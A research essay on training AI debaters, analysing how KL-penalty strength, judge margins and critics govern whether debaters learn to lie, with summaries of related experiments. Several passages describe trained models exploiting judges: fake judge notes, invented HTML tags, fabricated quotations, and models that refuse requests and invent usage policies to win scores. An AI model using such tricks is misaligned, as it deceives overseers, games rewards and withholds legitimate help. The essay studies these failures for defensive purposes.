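Differences between judges can be larger than the effect of the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people and several AI judges on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. The researchers wrote a true or a false belief into the instructions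 of some AI judges.

The table shows margins calculated from some of their results. It treats the judge's accuracy after the debate as the honest side's chance of winning, so the margin is that accuracy minus one half, as in the game where two debaters answer at once. The last column again assumes a false mass of 0.2 and β = 0.1.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Margin | Debater would lie |
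|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.08 | 10% |
| GPT-5.2, no belief given | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.40 | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no belief given | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, true belief given | 91.4% | 93.4% | 0.43 | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, false belief given | 13.1% | 8.1% | −0.42 | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, false belief given | 3.5% | 20.2% | −0.30 | 83% |

Debate moved people toward the truth, whereas hearing from a single advocate did not (51.3% before and 48.8% after), but the margin among human judges was small. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 with no belief given was not statistically significant. When its instructions included a false belief, it became slightly less accurate after hearing both sides. Telling a model what to believe creates a bias artificially, and the model may have treated the belief as an order, so the last two rows probably exaggerate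 the effect of an ordinary misconception.

A debater that cannot tell which judge it faces responds to the average margin. Averaged over true and false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4's margin was about 0.01, and at that margin a debater would lie 19% of the time. A debater that could tell would lie 0.3% of the time to the well-informed judge and 94% of the time to the misinformed one, or 47% on average. In the experiment, the debaters did not know the judge's belief. In training, the judge is usually the same model throughout, so debaters can learn what it believes.

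The judge's confidence might help identify questions with small margins. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% chose the true statement, a margin of 0.11. Among those who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% did, a margin of 0.24. About a quarter of these confident judgments were still wrong.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether debaters argue better for what they believe, rather than for what is correct. They asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, five times each, and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same when the question was reworded. The models then debated with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge, each arguing both for and against its own view. All four had higher Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength used in chess, when they argued for what they believed. This is evidence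 that honesty has a positive average margin even on questions with no answer key.

Some of their other results suggest that the margin varies a lot between questions. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge picked the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of which models argued or in what order. On a question with that rate, a debater's margin for honesty would be about 0.35 if it sincerely held the favored view and about −0.35 if it sincerely held the other. Before some debates, the researchers also let a model choose its side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with it. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely changed sides without such a description.

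When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in all but one pairing of models. Kovařík and Carey's warning sign implies that a trainer should distrust rewards from that format. When GPT-5 compared single arguments out of context, it rated those that went against the debater's own belief as clearer and more relevant. A judge who rewarded the quality of arguments, instead of deciding who was right, might therefore reward dishonesty more than honesty.

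### Whether models err where judges are weak

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, come close to measuring how false mass and margins are related. They had 15 models answer each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning 64 times, and had the same models judge a selection of the answers. They sorted the problems into four groups by how often the models solved them. The judges accepted correct answers less often on harder problems, but how often they rejected wrong ones showed no clear trend.

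The margin therefore tends to be smaller on harder problems, which also have the most false mass because the researchers defined difficulty by how often models fail. The three-class example assumes this pattern. It arises because judges doubt true answers to hard problems. The judges in this study saw no debate, and a good defense by the proposer might partly correct this doubt.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the errors of stronger models are harder to detect. A more capable reference policy may therefore have less false mass but a smaller margin on its remaining errors. In the odds formula, less false mass lowers the odds of lying while a smaller margin raises them, and the margin matters more at low temperatures. Cutting the false mass from 0.2 to 0.1 divides the odds by 2.25, but at β = 0.1 a drop of about 0.08 in the margin cancels this.

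The judge may also share the debater's mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong answers from themselves or their own family more often, but accepted those from other families slightly less often. Elasky and colleagues used a debater and a judge from the same developer in all five pairings they tested, as did Kenton and colleagues in their experiment. A judge from another developer might therefore produce larger margins on the questions that debaters get wrong.

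It is less clear whether changing the developer is enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they are generally accurate or come from the same developer. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which has models judge which of two responses is better, finds that errors are about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one. Judging responses is closer to what a debate judge does than answering multiple-choice questions is.

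*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. However, similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so shared mistakes may be spread over questions of all levels, including some that look easy. Sorting questions by difficulty would not find a popular misconception, for example, where the question seems simple but the debater and the judge both believe the wrong answer and the margin is negative.

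The evidence suggests that false mass and small margins tend to occur together, with many exceptions. Of the researchers cited here, only Kenton and colleagues trained debaters, and they report accuracy for all problems combined, so this evidence does not show which questions debaters lie on after training.

### A question-by-question test

The odds formula makes a prediction that an experiment could check directly. For each question i, let πᵢ be the trained debater's probability of a false answer, ρᵢ the reference's, and Δᵢ the margin. Then

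log( πᵢ/(1 − πᵢ) ) − log( ρᵢ/(1 − ρᵢ) ) = −Δᵢ/β.

A plot of the change in log-odds against the margin should be a straight line through the origin with a slope of −1/β. At β = 0.1, each extra 0.1 of margin should lower the log-odds by 1. If the line were flat, training would have reduced falsehoods equally on all questions, and they would not concentrate where margins are small. If the line missed the origin, training would have made the debater more or less truthful in general, beyond what the judge's rewards on each question explain.

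To run the test, a researcher would train debaters with a known β on questions with known answers, and keep the reference model. False answers to the same question may earn different rewards, so comparing individual answers is safer. According to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), the difference in reward between any two answers to a prompt equals, at the optimum, β times the difference in how much training raised their log-probabilities. The researcher can compute the log-probability of a fixed answer under both models, so there is no need to sample until a rare lie appears.

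The researcher would estimate the margins by running debates on those same answers, with the opponent and judge from the same point in training, since a judge's accuracy can change as debaters learn to exploit it. If the software rescales the rewards on each question, as group relative policy optimization does, the researcher has to use the rescaled margins.

Noise in the measured margins would be the main difficulty. With eight votes per debate, as in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the difference between two average votes has a standard error of about 0.25 when the judge is close to undecided, even if the votes are independent. If the true margins had a standard deviation of 0.2, this noise would reduce the fitted slope to 39% of its true value, and a β of 0.1 would be estimated as 0.26. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 1,250 votes per answer. Splitting the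 votes for each question into two halves and using one half as an instrument for the other would take fewer votes, and errors that are independent between the halves would not bias the slope.

A simpler regression would fit the reference policy's log-odds of a false answer against the margin. It would show whether models assign more probability to false answers where judges are weak, and it requires debates but no training.

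No published study appears to have run the main test on debaters. Research on related training methods often uses the formula without testing it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) adopts it as a simplifying assumption, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) computes the optimal policy by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt instead of training a model and comparing it with that policy.

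*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula implies the same relation while the policy is close to the reference policy, because the gain in reward is then about V/β and the divergence is about V/(2β²), where V is the variance of the reward under the reference policy. But the result is aggregated over all prompts, so it doesn't show whether the policy moved by the predicted amount on each question.

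Shapira and colleagues came nearest to a question-by-question test. They split their prompts by whether the reward model favored agreement or correction, then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, agreement with the user's error became more common on prompts where the reward model favored it and less common on the others. They had measured the rewards on responses from a different model, which makes the result more convincing. It confirms the direction of the change on two groups of prompts, but it does not test the slope, and picking the best of several samples differs from training with a KL penalty. They also found that a model agreed with users' errors more often after reinforcement learning than before, but they reported this for all prompts together.

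## Lowering the temperature when the judge can be fooled

When the margin is positive, lowering β always reduces lying. But the KL penalty also suppresses answers that fool the judge, so lowering β makes those answers more common. One question can have many false answers that lose to the truth and a few that beat it, so a trainer cannot choose β just by checking whether the truth wins on average.

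### Inherited and learned falsehoods

Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp( u(y)/β ) / Z, so an answer becomes more common exactly when its reward exceeds β log Z. This threshold lies between the reference policy's average reward and the highest reward available, and it rises as β falls. The debater inherits false answers below the threshold from the reference policy, but gives them less often than the reference did. It learns to give false answers above the threshold more often than the reference did because they win.

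In an invented example, the reference policy gives the truth a probability of 80%, ordinary lies 19.99%, and a single exploit 0.01%. The exploit might be a false solution that ends with a fake note from the judge. Against a fixed opponent, the judge accepts the truth 70% of the time, ordinary lies 20%, and the exploit 90%.

| β | Ordinary lies | Exploit | All false answers | Accepted by the judge |
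|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 19.99% | 0.01% | 20% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 8.4% | 0.02% | 8.4% | 65.8% |
| 0.2 | 2.0% | 0.03% | 2.0% | 69.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.26% | 69.9% |
| 0.08 | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.20% | 70.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.001% | 0.68% | 0.68% | 70.1% |
| 0.03 | about 0 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 71.8% |
| 0.02 | about 0 | 73% | 73% | 84.7% |

The best β can be calculated. Let A and E be the reference probabilities of ordinary lies and exploits, a the truth's advantage over an ordinary lie, and b the exploit's advantage over the truth. The odds of a false answer are proportional to A exp(−a/β) + E exp(b/β), and setting the derivative with respect to 1/β to zero gives

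β* = (a + b) / log( aA / (bE) ).

A middle value of β is best whenever aA is larger than bE and some exploit exists. Without exploits, a lower β is always better. If bE is at least as large as aA, training on this judge's verdicts makes the debater less truthful than the reference at every β, so it is better not to train. In the example, the best value, β*, is 0.082, and the debater then gives false answers 0.20% of the time. If the exploit were ten times rarer under the reference, β* would be 0.065 and the debater would give false answers 0.039% of the time.

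Setting β too low is much worse than setting it too high. At four times the best value, 5% of answers are false, and at a quarter of the best value, 68% are. An exploit's rarity gives little protection at low temperatures, because the exploit becomes more likely than the truth once β falls below b / log( ρ(truth)/ρ(exploit) ). This threshold is 0.022 in the example, and it is still 0.007 for an exploit with a reference probability of one in a trillion, which nobody would find by sampling the reference model.

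### The margin on the debater's own answers

More generally, the same calculation shows that, for a fixed opponent, the derivative of the log-odds of a false answer with respect to 1/β equals the average reward of the debater's current false answers minus that of its current true ones. Lowering β slightly therefore makes the debater more truthful as long as its current true answers earn a higher average reward than its current false ones.

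In the example, that margin is 0.50 under the reference, 0.25 at β = 0.1, zero at the best β and −0.20 at β = 0.05. The margin falls even though the judge stays the same, because the ordinary lies disappear and the false answers that remain are the ones that fool the judge. A trainer who measured the margin only before training would find 0.50 and keep lowering β. If the critic is also learning, as in the proposer–critic game, the trainer has to measure the margin again with the current critic.

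Measuring the share of false answers requires some questions with known answers, because the reward can rise even as that share grows. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward, which is never negative, so the judge's acceptance rate keeps rising as β falls. In the table, the acceptance rate rises from 70% to 85% while the share of false answers rises from 0.2% to 73%.

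A single training run can produce the same sequence of policies as lowering β. Suppose there is no penalty, and each step multiplies an answer's probability by exp(ηu), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities. After t steps, the policy is the optimal one for a penalty with β = 1/(ηt). If the debater in the example were most truthful after 1,000 steps, the exploit would become more likely than the truth after about 3,700. Stopping early is therefore equivalent to choosing a middle β, and the trainer again needs questions with known answers to decide when to stop.

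### Rewards with extreme errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward has no upper limit. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any small ε there is a policy with an average reward above M and a divergence from the reference below ε. They write the measured reward as true value plus error. If the extreme rewards come from errors, such a policy can get an enormous reward with almost no gain in true value.

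The proof slightly raises the probability of a very rare, very large reward. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference. At t = 1,000, raising this probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds at least 1 to the average reward, with a divergence of only about 0.006. At t = 1,000,000, raising it to one in a million also adds at least 1, with a divergence of about 0.00001. If the probability were exp(−t) instead, the same gain at t = 1,000 would require a divergence of about 1. In the formula for the optimal policy, a heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite at every β, so there is no optimum.

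Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this case, and a debate judge's score is normally bounded between zero and one. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy with divergence D can then raise its average reward by at most √(D/2). For a divergence of 0.006, the gain is at most about 0.055. A trainer who instead rewarded debaters with the log-odds of the judge's verdict, which can be arbitrarily large, would lose this limit.

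The bound does not stop ordinary exploitation. The rewards in the example are bounded, and the exploit still takes over at β = 0.02, with a divergence of about 6.2. The paper's more encouraging theorem does not apply to debate either. Under that theorem, true value grows without limit as β goes to zero if value has no upper limit and value and error are light-tailed and independent of each other. In debate, an answer's truth is bounded, and the judge's errors depend on the answer, since they are largest for persuasive falsehoods.

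Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Reward models like these seem more at risk from exploits that the reference policy could plausibly write than from bizarre strings.

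### What the penalty does in experiments

The experiments in this part test the penalty but not debate, because the model was trained without an opponent. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In one condition, a program rewarded correct final answers and correct formatting. In the other, a small language model scored the solution from 1 to 5. Although this judge was given the correct answer, the trained model learned to fool it with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

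| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

The penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points with the program and made little difference to the larger model's. With the judge, the larger model learned mathematics when the penalty was applied and lost nearly all its mathematical ability when it wasn't. The smaller model's figures are averages of three runs, while the larger model's apparently come from single runs, so the size of this benefit is uncertain. Ackermann and colleagues propose a different penalty, on the size of the gradient, which did better than the KL penalty in all four conditions.

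They also used a learned reward model to train models to follow general instructions, and searched for the best β at each model size. GPT-4.1-Nano then compared the models' responses with reference responses. The 1.5B model won 20.6% of comparisons before reinforcement learning, 21.7% after training without a penalty (β = 0) and 27.6% with the best penalty. For the 3B model the figures were 26.3%, 44.2% and 52.8%. An infinite β would leave the model at its starting point, so an intermediate β beat both extremes, as the example predicts when a judge has exploitable errors.

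Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the KL penalty did little to stop models from exploiting the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, they trained models against judges that had learned to imitate the ratings of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, the training reward kept rising while the stronger model's ratings fell. Exploitation was similar with penalties from β = 0.001 to β = 0.1.

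This may only mean that the penalties were weak. Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO, which rescales the rewards. At β = 0.1, if one answer scores one standard deviation above another, the formula multiplies its odds against the other by exp(10), or about 22,000. A penalty that weak would hold back only very rare exploits. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) also reports that a KL penalty only marginally changed how models sought loopholes in simulated rule systems.

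Models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring learned a more elaborate falsehood. They refused the user's request, made up a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. This fooled both gpt-oss-120b, whose ratings were supposed to be the standard, and GPT-4.1. A Llama model with eight billion parameters won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash this way. These runs had no KL penalty by default.

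### Falsehoods that the judge scores as highly as the truth

Some false answers earn the same reward as the truth, and the formula leaves their odds unchanged. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show in *Wrong the Same Way* that real training can move those odds in either direction, because one network answers all the questions.

The researchers trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplications, each with 100 possible answers, so they could compute every probability exactly. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct answer and one planted wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same planted answer but kept the total number of grading errors fixed. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. After training without a KL penalty, this fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own planted answer. When all 64 problems shared one,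 it ended at 16.0%, with wide variation between runs, and at a higher learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points.

If the judge accepts a wrong answer on only one problem, that answer gets no reward on the other 63. Training makes it less likely on those problems and, because the problems share parameters, on the one where it is accepted too. This doesn't happen when the judge accepts the same wrong answer on every problem. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared the planted answer no longer mattered.

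A KL penalty pulls the model back toward the reference's mix of right and wrong answers. When each problem had its own planted answer, raising β to 0.3 lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty preserved errors from the reference that training would otherwise have removed. The penalty helps only if training without it would produce a worse mix than the reference's.

For debate, this suggests that a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, is more dangerous than a false belief the judge holds about one question. It also suggests that trainers should fix the judge's shared errors first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to the grader that removed the same number of errors. True accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared error and 90.9% after removing the scattered ones, and the gap grew to 38 points at the higher learning rate. The model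 was very small and the errors were planted, so the gaps may differ in size for language models.

Kenton and colleagues report a pattern in large models that fits this. Training with true answers improved the reward much more on the training problems than on new ones, while gains in the reward from a judge carried over better. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

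### What a critic adds

A critic can improve the trade-off by making the judge less likely to accept exploits. Suppose a critic's objections in the example reduced the judge's acceptance of the exploit from 90% to 75% and changed nothing else. At β = 0.02, false answers would fall from 73% to 0.15%. The best β would be 0.056, where 0.034% of answers would be false. If the critic brought the exploit's acceptance below that of the truth, a lower β would always be better again.

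Four sets of experiments provide evidence on whether critics do this. None reports using a KL penalty, so they show what an opponent achieves without one but don't establish which β is best when there is a critic. All four measure correctness, so their error rates don't separate inability from any dishonesty.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with training a lone proposer on the judge's verdicts and with training on true answers. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the validation problems on its own, and the proposer soon surpassed it.

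| Training | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Lone proposer, judge's verdicts | 72.6% |
| Debate, judge's verdicts | 74.7% |
| Lone proposer, true answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's verdicts and true answers. The comparison uses three runs of the lone proposer, four of debate and one with true answers. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

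They consider it more important that debate stayed near its peak. They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge accepts all the correct solutions and no wrong ones. The coefficient is positive if the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones, zero if it accepts both equally often, and negative if it accepts correct ones less often, so it has the same sign as the average margin. For the lone proposer, the coefficient fell steadily while the reward rose and accuracy declined, much as in the lower rows of the invented table. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In debate, the judge remained reliable for much longer.

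Part of this stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The debate proposer had therefore probably moved less from its starting point after the same number of steps, which by itself delays exploitation, as a higher β would. Slower learning does not obviously explain the higher peak.

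Most of the errors that remain after debate training are probably failures of ability. At its peak, the debate proposer was wrong on 25.3% of problems. The model trained on true answers had no judge to fool, and it was still wrong on 22.7%. The difference of 2.6 points is a rough estimate of how much error a better reward could still remove, not a rate of lying.

Word limits for critics ranged from 50 to 150 words. At 150, the critics used bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues expect training to produce critics that exploit the judge unless something restricts them, though a tight word limit also keeps a critic from explaining a subtle error. The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critics then made up quotations and falsely said that the proposer had misread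 the problem. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable, and accuracy came close to that of debate with the normal judge.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which critics increasingly exploited the judge. The debaters were Qwen3-30B models trained on harder problems from the MATH dataset, and the judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout, and ended between that of a lone proposer trained on the judge's verdicts and that of one trained on true answers. Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a version with four turns, the critic first agreed with the proposer, then attacked the solution in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

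The proposer's accuracy can rise in these conditions because training compares several solutions to the same problem. The proposer still learns to be correct as long as the judge rejects wrong solutions more often than right ones, however harsh it is overall. The margin can therefore stay positive while the judge's verdicts become less accurate. The published comparison used a single random seed, and Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of the problems, so there was less to learn.

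A 2026 extension of Irving and colleagues' image game varied the optimization pressure directly. The judge saw four of an image's 36 cells, and the players searched for the cells that helped them most. To weaken a player, the researchers had it rank its options and pick at random from the top fraction, a method called quantilization. Picking from the top 1% makes any option at most 100 times as likely as it would be under random choice, which limits the divergence from random choice to log(100), or 4.6. Like β, the fraction controls how much a player can exploit the judge.

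As the choice of cells went from random to fully optimized, the accuracy of a lone adviser's answer fell by between 3.1% and 22.8% across six image datasets. When an opponent chose half the cells, accuracy stayed roughly flat, ending between 4.0% below and 1.8% above its starting value. The best setting for the lone adviser was close to no optimization. The opponent mostly prevented the loss of accuracy, since even at the best setting debate was at most 2.9% more accurate than random evidence. When the researchers trained the judge on the games, so that it learned to expect selected evidence, debate no longer clearly beat the lone adviser. The benefit in this game therefore seems to have come from protecting a judge that had not learned to expect such selection. Randomly chosen cells are also informative in a way that randomly chosen arguments on a real question might not be.

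Arcadia Alignment optimized against the judge by sampling instead of training. For each of 28 programming, proof and puzzle questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every pair. The researchers then calculated how accurate the proposer would be if it always gave the highest-scoring of n solutions. On the programming questions, choosing among up to 20 solutions by the judge's score alone made the proposer win more often but be right less often. Adding a critique removed this effect. On the visual puzzles, choosing by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points.

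Choosing the most damaging critiques barely raised average accuracy. It helped on five of the ten programming questions, because the stronger critiques contained a working counterexample, but hurt on one question where even the best critic could not find one. Adding a turn for the proposer to reply raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

Choosing the best of n samples applies far less pressure than a long training run. It makes any answer at most n times as likely, and the KL divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 2 for n = 20. In the invented example, the exploit's probability could rise from 0.01% to at most 0.2% with n = 20, while training at β = 0.02 raises it to 73%. Because the method treats each question separately, it cannot show a trick spreading from one question to all the others, as Arcadia Alignment acknowledges.

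## Penalties and sampling rules that can reduce the probability to zero

At any positive β, the usual penalty preserves some of the reference's lies, and a low β also lets exploits spread. Some other penalties, and some changes to how the debater picks an answer, can reduce the probability of lying to exactly zero, though only on certain questions. The rates below are calculated from the model unless a sentence names an experiment.

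### Three penalties on one example

In the earlier example question, the reference lies 20% of the time, the margin is 0.5, and β = 0.1. Under the usual penalty, KL(π‖ρ), the odds formula gives p = 0.17%, where p is the debater's probability of lying.

Swapping the two policies gives KL(ρ‖π), the average of log(ρ/π) over answers drawn from the reference. The names are confusing here: *RSPO* (2025), a method for training language models by self-play under several penalties, uses "forward KL" for this swapped version and "reverse KL" for the usual one. Apart from a constant, the debater now maximizes

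−Δp − β ( 0.2 log( 0.2/p ) + 0.8 log( 0.8/(1 − p) ) ),

and setting the derivative to zero gives

0.2/p − 0.8/(1 − p) = Δ/β.

With Δ/β = 5, the probability of lying p is 3.4%, about twenty times the rate under the usual penalty. When p is small, it is roughly 0.2 × β/Δ, so halving β only halves p. Reducing p to one in a million requires a β of 0.0000025, compared with 0.040 under the usual penalty.

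The third option is a chi-squared penalty, (β/2) Σ (π − ρ)²/ρ. With two answers, the sum equals 6.25 (p − 0.2)², and setting the derivative of the penalized reward to zero gives

p = 0.2 ( 1 − 0.8 Δ/β ).

The right side is zero at Δ = β/0.8 and negative for larger margins. A probability cannot be negative, so the best policy never lies when the margin is at least β/0.8. For β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.125.

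| β | KL(π‖ρ) | KL(ρ‖π) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2% | 14.0% | 12.0% |
| 0.5 | 8.4% | 10.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.0% | 6.0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.17% | 3.4% | 0 |
| 0.02 | about 3 in 10¹² | 0.8% | 0 |

At the same β, the three penalties are nearly equal for small moves away from the reference, which is why the top row is so even, but they differ greatly for large ones. The swapped penalty would need a β of 0.0042 to match the usual penalty's 0.17%. Some papers also omit the factor of one half in the chi-squared penalty, which doubles the margin needed to reach zero. A trainer who switches penalties therefore has to tune β again.

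### Why the slope decides

Under the usual KL penalty, a debater always gains by lying with some small probability p. Shifting probability to the lie reduces the penalty, and the reduction per unit shifted grows without limit as p approaches zero. With the arguments of the KL penalty swapped, the reduction grows even faster, in proportion to 1/p. Under the chi-squared penalty, the reduction per unit is never more than 1.25β, or 0.125 when β = 0.1. This is less than the 0.5 lost in reward, so the debater does best by never lying.

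Whether a penalty rules out perfect honesty as the optimum depends on its slope at zero, not its size there. Perfect honesty has a finite penalty under KL(π‖ρ) and an infinite one under KL(ρ‖π), but both rule it out. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), a paper on learning in repeated games, makes the same point about entropy, which has a finite value at the boundary but an infinite slope. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) defines a penalty as "steep" if its slope becomes infinite wherever a probability reaches zero. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) notes that players with a steep penalty keep every action in use, while those with a non-steep one can drop a bad action in finite time.

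Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, give the general formula for penalties of the form Σ ρ f(π/ρ), where f is strictly convex and the reference has full support. An answer can get a probability of exactly zero only if the slope of f at zero is finite. For the chi-squared penalty, in the scaling used here, their formula becomes

π(y) = ρ(y) × max( 0, 1 + ( u(y) − τ )/β ),

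where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with the average of the two, has an infinite slope at zero, so it preserves every lie too.

Under the chi-squared formula, the last remaining lie drops to zero probability once its margin reaches β/ρ(truth). In the earlier example with one blatant lie and five subtle ones, the blatant lie has zero probability at β = 0.1. The subtle lies, which have a margin of 0.1, still have a combined probability of 1.2% and disappear only once β falls to 0.08. On the hard questions of the three-class example, with a margin of 0.05 and a false mass of one half, the debater lies 37.5% of the time at β = 0.1, compared with 38% under the usual KL penalty. Changing the penalty therefore mostly eliminates lies that were already rare and barely reduces the ones that make up most of the residual.

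### Sparse equilibria, with and without a critic

Exact zeros can also occur when several players adapt to each other. In *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, Gui and Taşkesen (2025) study players whose payoffs include random noise. Each player knows the distribution of the noise on each action but not the joint distribution, and assumes the most favorable one. They prove that the equilibria are the Nash equilibria of a regularized game in which the distribution of the noise determines the penalty. Exponential noise leads to the familiar formula with a weight on each action, which gives every action a positive probability. Uniform noise leads to sparsemax, which subtracts a common threshold from every action's score and sets any negative result to zero.

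Sparsemax corresponds to a squared-distance penalty that, unlike the chi-squared penalty, does not divide by the reference's probabilities. This penalty works well when there are only a few possible actions. But a language model spreads its probability over a very large number of wordings, and under this penalty a slight difference in reward would eliminate most of them, including honest ones.

In debate, whether lying reaches zero also depends on the critic. If both players in the proposer–critic game have a chi-squared penalty, with the same references as before, the proposer still lies 3.1% of the time at β = 0.1, compared with 5.7% under the usual penalty. The critic checks only 4.7% of answers, which gives honesty a margin of 0.128, just short of the 0.143 needed to eliminate lying. At β = 0.07 or below, lying is exactly zero even though the critic never checks, because honesty has a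 margin of 0.1 against a critic who always bluffs. If the judge instead favors the lie whenever the critic bluffs, no value of β eliminates lying, because the debate is then a true inspection game.

### Exploration and exploits under each penalty

The chi-squared penalty makes rare answers hard to learn. If rewards range from zero to one and β is 0.1, training can make an answer at most 11 times as likely as under the reference, while the usual KL penalty allows a factor of about 22,000. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) also proves that if the chi-squared divergence may not exceed ε, an answer with reference probability δ can rise only to about √(εδ). With ε = 1, a true answer that the reference gives once in a million samples could reach a probability of 0.1%. The same limit on KL divergence would let it reach 9.5%.

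The same restriction is useful when the judge has a blind spot. The table gives the total probability of false answers in the previous section's exploit example, where the judge accepts one very rare falsehood more often than the truth.

| Penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖ρ) | 0.26% | 73% |
| KL(ρ‖π) | 60% | 92% |
| Chi-squared | 0.03% | 0.11% |

The swapped KL penalty does worst because it weights each answer by the reference's probability. It penalizes a shift toward the exploit only for the probability taken from other answers, however rare the exploit was under the reference. Under the chi-squared penalty, the exploit overtakes the truth only when β falls to about 0.00004.

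That protection covers rare falsehoods. If a falsehood is common and the judge prefers it, the chi-squared penalty can reduce the honest answer's probability to exactly zero. This happens with a false mass of one half, β = 0.1 and a margin of −0.2, whereas the KL penalty would leave the honest answer with a probability of 12%. A debater that never gives the honest answer gets no reward for it, so ordinary training could not restore it even if someone later fixed the judge.

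In practice, a softmax network can only approach zero, and noise in training makes the result less exact. *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that players who learn from noisy feedback at a constant learning rate don't generally settle at the equilibrium. In strongly monotone games, which include debate with a chi-squared penalty, they keep returning to a neighborhood of the equilibrium whose size depends on the noise.

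### When only one strategy is left

A steep penalty can still make lying extremely rare, but responses also become less varied. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) study strategies, meaning groups of responses that training strengthens or weakens together. They prove that under a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty with a full-support reference, for any ε > 0, the best strategy gets at least 1 − ε of the probability once its lead in reward, divided by β, passes a finite threshold. If the best strategy is honest, lies can be made arbitrarily rare, but so are other honest strategies that earn slightly less.

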